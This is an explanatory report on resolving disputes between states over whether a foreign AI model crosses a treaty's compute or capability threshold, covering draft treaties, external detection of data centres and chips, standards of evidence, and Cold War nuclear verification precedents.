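# Resolving disputes between states over whether a foreign AI model falls under a treaty

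## What a dispute over treaty coverage is about

Suppose two states have joined a treaty on advanced artificial intelligence that applies only to models above a certain threshold. Each state has promised to report its own such models to the treaty's organization. State A comes to believe that state B has trained such a model and not reported it. B may deny that the model exists, or it may acknowledge the model but say that it falls below the threshold or outside the treaty's definition.

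A coverage dispute is a disagreement between states over whether a particular AI model is a covered model, meaning one to which a treaty's obligations apply. In this report, A is the accusing state and B is the accused state. B's duties to report the model, admit inspectors or stop training begin only if the model is covered. No treaty that sets a threshold for covered models is in force in December 2026, so the rules for AI exist only as drafts and proposals. But states have had the same kind of dispute for decades under arms control, trade, water and environmental treaties, and that record is the best available guide to which procedures work.

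### How a threshold works

The more common kind of threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic steps on specialized chips, which gradually adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The treaty sets a number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, and covers any model that took more than that to train.

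*International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), found that most recent proposals for an international agreement work this way. The proposed thresholds differ widely. Miotti and Wasil suggest 10²¹ FLOP, Bilge 10²³, Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵, which is ten thousand times the lowest. A model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP would be covered by the first two schemes but not the other two.

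Computation is a practical yardstick because more of it tends to produce a more capable model, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and it requires physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, which outsiders have some chance of tracking. But it is only a proxy for capability. As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach the same capability, so a fixed limit allows stronger models every year. Miotti and Wasil would therefore have the parties review the limit at least annually, and Heim and Koessler think every couple of months may be necessary. Unless the treaty specifies which date counts, frequent revision would cause disputes over models trained under one limit and discovered under a lower one.

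The other kind of threshold is based on measured capability. A model falls under the treaty if it scores above a set mark on a test that the parties have accepted in advance, such as a set of tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws. Capability is closer to what governments worry about, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and the tests are immature. PauseAI proposes a capability criterion alongside its computation figure but concedes that the criterion may be hard to enforce.

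The choice of threshold also affects declaration, which means reporting a model to the treaty organization. With a computation threshold, a state can declare a model before training begins, based on an estimate, but with a capability threshold it has to wait until someone has tested the model. The first tester will usually be the developer. An honest state with a weak testing team could therefore fail to declare a covered model because it didn't know the model was covered.

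### Two proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is one of the fullest drafts, with fifteen articles and commentary. It was published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training, the further training of an existing model.

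These figures are low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the draft would have forbidden it. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, reach 10²² FLOP in around a week and would need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

The draft requires states to declare both training runs and hardware. Before a monitored run starts, the state must give the treaty's technical body all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP it will use, though the body's staff may have to read sensitive material under supervision at the site. American and Chinese inspectors must be physically present and must each approve the run in writing. Every cluster larger than sixteen H100s or their equivalent must be in a declared facility, and the state must update its register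 of these clusters at least every 90 days. A state that wanted to hide a large training run would therefore have to hide the chips too, or misreport what declared chips were doing.

An executive council governs all this. It begins with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body, the draft's version of a secretariat, sits below the council. Its director-general can change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and either member can veto it. According to MIRI's *Summary*, other articles give a state five days to answer an inquiry, provide for short-notice inspections, and permit protective actions from sanctions to targeted military force.

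Scher and colleagues say they would have preferred a capability threshold, but they chose one based on computation because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The technical body may test models only to decide whether the FLOP figures need changing, so a good score does not exempt a model from the treaty.

Scholefield and colleagues proposed a looser design, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in March 2025. It uses computation only as a first filter. Public AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models, such as Britain's) would evaluate each model above the threshold during development, and if they judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that development paused. The institutes would also set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it. The treaty would ideally cover both civilian and military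 models, and it would need both the United States and China to be effective.

MIRI's draft sets a numerical threshold, so states would argue about how many operations there were and which ones count. Under the conditional treaty, they would also argue about whose evaluation to believe. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, so institutes would probably have to recognize one another's results. In a coverage dispute, the accused state's own institute would then have the best evidence, and the proposal's list of provisions includes no procedure for resolving another institute's disagreement.

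### Fact, measurement and interpretation

B's possible answers to A raise three separate questions, and the states could easily send one of them to a body that cannot answer it.

One is a question of fact, namely whether the model exists and how B trained it. Suppose a data centre in B has 2,000 H100 chips, each capable of 990 trillion operations a second. If all of them trained a single model for sixty days at 40 per cent of that rate, they performed about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the threshold for MIRI's ban. If B used only a fifth of the chips for training and the rest to answer customers' queries with an older model, the training run used about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the threshold for the ban but far above the threshold for reporting. No one could distinguish these two cases from a satellite photograph of the building. Somebody has to count chips, read logs and talk to engineers,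 which is work for a secretariat with inspectors rather than a council of diplomats.

Measurement disputes begin after both sides accept that the model exists. Suppose the treaty covers any model that completes 60 per cent of an agreed set of hacking tasks. B's laboratory reports 52 per cent, and A's institute, testing the same model, gets 66 per cent. They may both be reporting honestly. Scholefield and colleagues point out that changes to the prompts can shift results significantly, and prompting is only one part of elicitation, the work of bringing out what a model can do, which also includes tools and further training. The natural remedy is another test, run by people with proper access to the model under a protocol that both states accepted beforehand. These testers would not have to certify that the model is safe, which the British institute says evaluations cannot currently do. A high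 score does not prove that a model is dangerous either, but if the treaty defines its threshold as a score, the score is enough to settle whether the model is covered.

Counting computation also raises measurement problems, but careful treaty wording can remove some of them. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or with coarser 8-bit ones, and a developer might argue that an 8-bit operation should count as half. MIRI's draft uses either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations would therefore break the ban, even though counting each as half would reduce the total to 6 × 10²³.

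The remaining question is one of interpretation, and the parties can disagree about it even if they agree on all the numbers. Suppose a company in B downloads a model that somebody else trained before the treaty with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and fine-tunes it (trains it a little further for a particular purpose) with another 5 × 10²² FLOP. The total is far over the limit, but the new training alone is well under it. MIRI's draft treats any training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, so the company stays below the 10²³ limit but must report the run because it exceeds 10²². However, the draft applies that limit to a single run, so the parties could argue in good faith about whether ten successive runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on the same model should be added together.

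Other cases fit the definitions less well:

- **Merged models.** A developer can combine the parameters of two finished models, sometimes by simple averaging, at almost no cost in computation. The draft defines a training run as a process that "optimizes" parameters by search or learning, and averaging arguably does neither.
- **Distilled models.** A small model can learn from the outputs of a large one and take on much of its ability. The draft counts the small model's training. It does not say whether to add the computation that the large model spent on producing the lessons.
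- **Systems of several models.** Five models, each trained with 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, might share out a task among themselves. Each is below the monitoring level. A capability threshold could catch the combination, provided the treaty lets testers examine the system as a whole.

States may also dispute whose model it is. A company from B may train a model on rented chips in a third state, and the treaty has to specify which of the two governments should have declared it. This practice is common enough that the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on it for Chinese customers in November 2026, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

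Inspectors and testers could get every figure right and still be unable to resolve cases like these. Such cases need a body with authority to interpret the treaty, such as the executive council, the full conference of member states, or a panel of lawyers advised by engineers. Its ruling should also bind later cases, since the same question will arise with the next merged model. It may be worth asking for the ruling early, because if the definition excludes merged models, A has no need to inspect the data centre where B made one.

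### The diplomatic position in December 2026

Neither proposal is close to adoption, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is a binding treaty, but it sets no threshold of computation or capability, and it leaves parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). When presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to remarks by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that AsiaOne reported.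 None of these agreements limits which AI models either country may train. The title of Euronews' report of the same day summarises the two presidents' positions: *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation would mean agreeing on common baselines for the most advanced systems and on common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A capability threshold would need such methods, and states have yet to agree on them.

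## How a state comes to suspect an undeclared foreign model

From abroad, a state can observe buildings, electricity use, chips and people, and sometimes the finished model, but it has to infer the computation itself.

Until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, states verified nuclear arms agreements entirely through national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues doubt that this would be enough for AI. Unlike a missile silo, which has one purpose, a chip can train a forbidden model one month and answer customers' questions the next. The researchers expect national intelligence to support cooperative checks such as inspections, mainly by making it risky for a state to leave something out of its declarations.

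### Buildings, power and chips

Large data centres are hard to hide because they have to shed so much heat. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW). Operators generally cool a site this size with cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

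*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can dependably detect only data centres with around 10,000 chips or more. The figure comes from a single test, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the test involved no deliberate hiding. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a state could build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water, or put the data centre inside a power station. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal but do not rule it out.

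Satellite images are more useful once A knows where to look. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, compared pictures of a construction site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the developer's announcements. In April 2025 the developer said the steel structures were complete, but a picture from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. A could catch a false declaration about a building in the same way. But FAS found satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown sites or following activity inside finished ones.

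Electricity records can show that a site runs at a steady load day and night, but this is true of cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories as well as data centres. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. A would also need to obtain the records, which B's utilities are unlikely to hand over.

Chip sales are easier to trace, since one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten report that public information identifies the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, while one catalogue of large data centres gives locations for only 15 per cent of the chips. They estimate that about a million chips remain unaccounted for after further tracing, enough to fill fifty sites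 of 20,000 chips each. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many smaller sites.

A sales record has limits too. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, distinguish checks on where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. A sales record may help with the first two but not the third. Smuggling is also a weaker sign of an undeclared model than it looks. A company in B might smuggle chips only because A's export controls prevent it from buying them, and then use them for something the treaty allows.

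### People, intercepts and the model itself

A needs inside information to learn what the chips were doing. An intercepted training log would be about the best evidence A could get, because it could show the number of operations directly. More often A would have fragments, such as an email in which a manager mentions a figure that may be a plan or a boast. Harack and colleagues warn against relying on intelligence services for this, because security practices change and a source available one year may be lost the next.

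Whistleblowers may know details that an intercept lacks, such as when a run started, how long it lasted and whether managers told staff to keep it off the register. Wasil and colleagues point to the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three informants exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch, which led to a settlement of $415 million and $83 million in awards. An engineer in a secret state programme faces greater obstacles than a banker in New York, because B can restrict the work to loyal people and punish anyone who talks. A also has to consider that an informant may hold a grudge or be working for B.

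*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives people a larger role than satellites. Three of its six layers of verification are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, while satellite images are a supplement. The paper describes the effectiveness of all three layers as unclear. How well whistleblower programmes work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, so hiding a violation that needs hundreds of engineers is riskier than hiding one that needs ten.

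If B's developer publishes the model's weights (another name for its parameters), A can download the model and test it as thoroughly as it likes. This gives A strong evidence of the model's capability, but weaker evidence of how much computation its training took, because A can count the parameters in the file but can't tell how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model learned from. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. A model with 400 billion parameters would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it learned from 15 trillion tokens and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it learned from 25 trillion.

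Many developers don't publish a model's weights but let the public use the model through a website or an API. If it solves hard problems, state A learns that it is at least that capable. Poor answers are less informative, because the company may be offering the public a smaller version or blocking certain requests. Measuring the model's capabilities properly requires testers with fuller access.

Both of these sources depend on the developer releasing something. If a laboratory in B trains a model and lets only its own staff or the army use it, A can't download the weights or query the model. The absence of a public model is then no evidence of compliance, since A would see none either way. A might notice effects, such as a new weapon or a sudden run of unusually good products, but these would come late and could have other causes. A therefore has to rely on evidence about buildings, power,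 chips and people.

### Estimating a training run from outside

Suppose the treaty's threshold is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and A has found a suspicious site. A can estimate the largest training run there with one multiplication:

training computation = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. A believes B has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and assumes 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The result is 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a quarter above the threshold.

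Moderate changes to these assumptions make a large difference:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Utilisation | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Days | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Training computation (FLOP) | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

The high figure is almost seven times the low one, and the threshold lies between them. Better satellites would not solve this. Even if A knew there were exactly 20,000 chips, the range would still run from 2.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶, because most of the uncertainty comes from utilisation and duration. A could learn those from an insider or a log, but not from a photograph.

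The range for the number of chips may also be too narrow. Wasil and colleagues propose estimating computation from energy use, though they expect the method to catch only large violations. FAS describes an attempt to estimate the power capacity of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis by counting its cooling units. The estimate was 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW. With the same proportional error, estimates for a 20 MW site would range from about 13,000 to 33,000 chips. Average power consumption is also typically only 60 to 80 per cent of a site's capacity, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres.

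All these figures assume that every chip was used for a single model. If half the chips were serving customers, the central estimate would drop to 3.1 × 10²⁵ and B would be in compliance.

A lower threshold makes a breach easier to infer from the estimated computation, but it also makes the site harder to find. MIRI's draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and even the low estimate is nineteen times that. To prove compliance, B would have to show that no single run used more than about 5 per cent of the computation. But at the central assumptions, around 320 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, and satellites have little chance of detecting a site that small. Reaching 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same period would take about 16,000 chips, and A has a fair chance of spotting a site of that size. B could lower that chance by running about 4,000 chips for a year instead.

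Even if A knew exactly how many operations B's first training run used, it would still be uncertain about the model's capability, and would underestimate it more often than overestimate it. B may have better algorithms than A assumes, and satellites cannot reveal them. B can also produce a strong model by distilling a larger one, in a run too small to attract attention. Later training is hard to spot too, because much of it consists of having the model attempt problems and reinforcing the successful attempts, and from outside a data centre this looks much like answering customers. An estimate based on the first training run can therefore put a model below a capability threshold that it actually exceeds.

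### How far weak evidence should move a suspicion

None of these clues is likely to settle the matter, so A needs to weigh them, which it can do with Bayes' rule. A starts with a prior, which is how likely it thought a violation was before the new evidence, and adjusts it by how much more likely that evidence is if B has broken the treaty than if it has not.

Suppose A starts with a 5 per cent suspicion that a given site has hosted an undeclared covered model. It then learns that the site's operator bought chips through a shell company, which it considers four times as likely if there is a violation (say, 40 per cent against 10 per cent). Out of 1,000 such sites, 50 would be in violation, and the operators of 20 of those would have bought chips this way. So would the operators of 95 of the other 950 sites. The probability of a violation is therefore 20 out of 115, or about 17 per cent, which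 is more than three times A's initial suspicion but still means that B is probably not in violation.

A second clue of the same strength would raise the figure to 46 per cent and a third to 77, but only if the clues are independent. Cooling towers and a heavy electricity bill are not independent, because any large data centre has both. Once A has seen the towers, the bill adds almost nothing. Analysts who multiply such clues together can become nearly certain that an ordinary commercial site houses an undeclared model.

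Secrecy is a similarly weak clue, because many governments that are not hiding a violation also tend to be secretive. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his regime protected itself.

A state's prior suspicion matters as much as the evidence, and nobody has data from which to calculate it. A friendly state that put the chance of an undeclared model at 1 per cent would raise it to about 4 per cent after learning of the shell company, while a rival that started at 20 per cent would reach 50 per cent. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same fact, but each might think the other wilfully blind or paranoid.

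### Credible information and secret sources

A treaty therefore needs a standard of evidence for formal complaints. One plausible wording is "credible information". If almost any information qualifies, states will use complaints to harass rivals or to get a look at sites that interest them for other reasons. But if the standard requires proof, the procedure is useless, because A wants an investigation to find out whether its suspicion is right.

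A workable definition could begin with what A alleges. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026) examines how to turn goals for governing AI into concrete, checkable claims. A would allege, for example, that B trained a model with more than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a particular site between March and June, rather than that B is building dangerous AI, so that the secretariat would know which records to ask for. A should also have to offer at least one piece of evidence that others can examine, and explain why an ordinary data centre or a cryptocurrency mine does not account for it. It should not have to show that a violation is more likely than not, because even a 17 per cent chance of a serious breach is reason enough to ask B a question, though perhaps not to send inspectors.

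A may be unable to show its best evidence. Suppose it has intercepted a message that gives the exact size of the training run and that only six people in B received. If A quotes the figure, B will soon find the leak, and A will lose a source it may want for more important things. Harack and colleagues call this the disclosure dilemma, a term they take from work on nuclear intelligence by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson.

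The problem also distorts the argument between states. If A thinks the intercept is fifty times more likely with a violation than without one, the intercept and the shell company together raise A's estimate of the probability of a violation from 5 per cent to 91 per cent. Other governments that started at 5 per cent but know only about the shell company are at 17 per cent. A seems to them to be overreacting, and it cannot explain its higher estimate without revealing the intercept.

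A could show the intercept to the secretariat in confidence, but the secretariat's staff come from the member states, possibly including B. The risk is greater under MIRI's draft, where the executive council begins with only the United States and China, so a complaint by one against the other would give the accused the evidence. A could more safely use the intercept to learn where to look, then gather evidence it can publish, such as a commercial satellite photograph of the site. This protects the source, but the evidence A can publish will usually be weaker than what it knows, and sometimes there will be nothing to photograph.

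The treaty could help by forbidding concealment. If B built a roof to hide cooling equipment, A could then complain about the roof without first proving what was underneath. Some Cold War agreements forbade concealment, and also barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites. Such a ban would be new for a treaty with many members. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed a database of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment, all in treaties between two parties.

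### Automatic triggers

The same article, which Uppsala University published in June 2026, proposes a way to open a case without an accuser. A new organization would run a global monitoring network that collects data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with telemetry that operators volunteer. An anomaly in the computing data would automatically trigger the treaty's challenge procedure. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states have historically failed to request challenge inspections of suspected violators backed by a great power, and that verification should not depend on someone's willingness to accuse.

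This would also avoid the disclosure dilemma, because the warning would come from shared data and nobody would have to reveal a spy. A small country with no satellites would benefit as much as a large one.

The main danger is false alarms. Their number depends heavily on how the triggers are calibrated, which the Uppsala proposal leaves open. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. For a rough calculation, suppose there are 1,000 and five of them hide a violation. A trigger that catches four of the five each year and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would produce about 54 alarms, of which 50 would be false. A stricter trigger might flag only 0.5 per cent of compliant sites, cutting the false alarms to about five, but it would miss more violations.

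Including smaller sites would add many more false alarms. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, which is enough power for about 100 H100s. With the looser setting, 20,000 sites would produce about 1,000 false alarms a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has done this kind of work since 1957, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. A new inspectorate could not visit a thousand innocent data centres a year, and its members would probably stop taking the alarms seriously well before it tried to.

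The data would also be uneven, because some states publish detailed grid statistics and others publish none. The network would find more anomalies in states that publish more, so openness could lead to more accusations. A violator could withhold the voluntary telemetry, so missing data would have to count as an anomaly. If it knew the detection thresholds, it could also add chips slowly enough to stay below them.

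With the looser setting, an alarm is sixteen times as likely at a site that is violating the treaty as at a compliant one. But violations are so rare in the example of 1,000 large sites that only about 7 per cent of alarms would be correct. An alarm could reasonably oblige B to explain a site's power use or produce its chip records, which is little work for an honest operator. Sending inspectors automatically, as the Uppsala proposal implies, would require either a far more accurate trigger or a second, independent sign of a violation.

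## Past disputes over whether a weapon crossed a treaty limit

Washington and Moscow have disagreed over whether nuclear explosions, a cruise missile and a bomber fell within treaty limits. They largely ended the dispute about explosions by jointly measuring two of them. They never resolved the missile dispute, and the treaty collapsed. They used a written promise to avoid having to settle the bomber dispute.

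### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in July 1974, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons (kt). Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The choice of 150 kt was more political than technical. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the American arms control agency recommended 75 kt and Nixon proposed 100 kt in Moscow, but the US defence secretary insisted on at least 150 kt.

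The United States had no instruments at the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, so it estimated yields from seismic waves that reached stations thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists measure the size of the first waves to arrive, correct for distance and express the result on a logarithmic scale as a magnitude. They then work back to the yield from a formula:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

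The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield. The Americans knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada and of some French tests in the Sahara, but the Soviet Union had announced hardly any of its yields.

The formula based on Nevada tests overestimated the size of explosions at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The rock deep beneath the Nevada site is unusually hot and absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy, while Semipalatinsk lies on old, cold rock that transmits it well. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal at Semipalatinsk. American scientists had already seen this effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kt for their own 80 kt explosion on an Alaskan island.

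The constants that the US government used were classified, so the Soviet Union could not check the calculations behind the accusations. But the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives later estimates for both sites:

- Nevada: magnitude = 3.87 + 0.86 × log₁₀(yield)
- Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.77 × log₁₀(yield)

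Suppose the Soviet Union tests a 100 kt device, which the treaty allows. The logarithm of 100 is 2, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 1.54 = 5.99. An analyst who applies the Nevada constants calculates the logarithm of the yield as (5.99 − 3.87) ÷ 0.86, or about 2.465, which gives a yield of about 290 kt. The lawful test looks almost twice as large as the limit. With these constants, any Soviet test above about 48 kt would look like a violation.

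The Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests began reporting yields well over the limit soon after the two countries started observing it in 1976. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for geology, but it recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. With half the correction implied by the constants above, a test at exactly 150 kt would still be estimated at about 250 kt. The panel had accepted a higher risk of false accusations to reduce the risk of missing a violation. The government enlarged the correction several times over the following decade.

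### Accusations and random error

From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150 kt limit on nuclear tests. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that Soviet testing was consistent with the limit. Depending on the method used to estimate yield, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had a best estimate above 150 kt. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit.

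Neither result showed cheating. If a state tests at exactly the 150 kt limit, random error will put about half the measurements above it. American officials described their method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150 kt test would fall between 75 and 300 kt. At that accuracy, about one in three measurements of such a test would exceed 176 kt, the highest estimate for any of the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. That estimate comes from calculations by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues, reprinted by the Office of Technology Assessment. The six explosions averaged 153 kt when calculated from the first-arriving waves alone, and 150 kt when surface waves, which mostly bypass the hot rock, were included.

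Accusers also pointed out that the largest explosions at the Kazakh site grew markedly about two years after the treaty was signed. But they had also grown in the two years before it, and the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from its Arctic site.

Defence Department witnesses told Congress that a test estimated at 150 kt might really have been as large as 300, which made it sound as though a state could safely cheat. As van der Vink and Paine point out, a 300 kt test had less than a one in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 kt or below, and the same chance of being estimated above 600. A state that wanted to cheat could not control whether the estimate came out too low or too high, and every further test would add to the risk of exposure.

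Random error also shrinks when analysts combine independent methods. If each of n methods is accurate to within a factor of K, their combination is accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√n), so a factor of two falls to about 1.6 with two methods and 1.5 with three. But averaging does not correct a wrong constant, which shifts every reading in the same direction. Sykes had chosen a geological correction that made the first-arriving waves agree with the surface waves, so the averages were only as accurate as the formula for surface waves. Both sides needed an explosion of known yield at the Soviet site.

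The treaty's protocol addressed this problem by requiring each side to hand over the yields of two tests for each geologically distinct area, but only after ratification. Some American senators held up ratification because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough, so the two sides did not exchange the data, which would have improved the measurements, until June 1988.

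### Measuring two explosions together

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic measurements taken from a distance with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable down a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which its working part shortens indicates the yield. The method requires advance notice and a foreign team at the site. It also requires careful surveying, because an error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the bomb shifts the estimate by about 50 kt for a test near the limit.

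In 1987, specialists from US and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes the resulting plan to set off one explosion at each country's test site and have both sides measure it there. The two sides agreed in advance that each explosion would be between 100 and 150 kilotons. The Nevada test took place on 17 August 1988 and the Semipalatinsk test on 14 September.

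Both governments kept the official results classified, but newspapers published figures for each test. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, also calculated the yield of the Soviet explosion from seismic magnitudes, using formulas they had derived before the experiment.

| | Nevada | Semipalatinsk |
|---|---|---|
| American on-site measurement | 155–163 kt | 115 kt |
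| Soviet on-site measurement | No figure reported | 122 kt |
| Seismic estimate from a distance | 140 kt (Soviet) | 113 kt (Sykes and Ekstrom) |

The Nevada result was awkward for the United States because its preferred instrument, CORRTEX, indicated that it had broken the treaty, while the Soviet seismologists whose methods it had dismissed found that it had not. The State Department declared that the test was within the limit. It may well have been, since CORRTEX was stated to be accurate only to within a factor of 1.3, which allowed for an error of this size. American officials were now making the same argument about measurement error that the Soviet Union could have made for years.

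At Semipalatinsk the three figures were within 10 kt of one another. The result also helped in assessing old accusations of Soviet violations, because once seismologists know the yield of one explosion at a site, they can recalculate the yields of earlier tests there from existing records. Sykes and Ekstrom concluded that the comparison supported earlier findings of Soviet compliance. In its 1990 report the US government dropped the phrase "likely violation" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The treaty entered into force that December. According to the Arms Control Association, its verification methods are seismic monitoring, on-site yield measurements and inspections.

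The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* gives the usual view, that the experiment made agreement on verification and then ratification possible. Van der Vink and Paine are more sceptical. They argue that calibrated seismology would have been just as accurate, and that the administration promoted CORRTEX partly to delay a complete test ban, because a cable beside a declared bomb cannot detect a secret one. They also note that the American agencies judging whether the limits could be verified opposed further limits. Paine was not neutral either, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan. But even if the scientists had largely settled the technical question by 1988, their studies had not ended the accusations. Joint measurement gave both governments figures that their own teams had helped to produce,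 at a time when both wanted an agreement.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel. The limit therefore applied to how far a missile could fly, even if no one had seen it fly that far.

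In July 2014 the US State Department announced that Russia had violated the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile. It did not publicly identify the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017. Until then, Russian officials said they did not know which missile the US meant, although the US said it had privately given them details including the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests.

The US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, gave the fullest public account in November 2018. He said Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed test launcher if the missile was intended for ships or aircraft, and it allowed mobile launchers for short-range missiles. Each series of tests could therefore pass as lawful unless both used the same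 missile, and the United States did not publish the intelligence that would have shown that they did.

The treaty's forum for such complaints was the Special Verification Commission, made up of delegations from the parties. When it discussed the dispute in November 2016 and December 2017, the United States repeated its charge and Russia denied it. The commission had no independent member who could decide between them. The United States also could not demand to see the missile, because the treaty's right to on-site inspections had expired in 2001.

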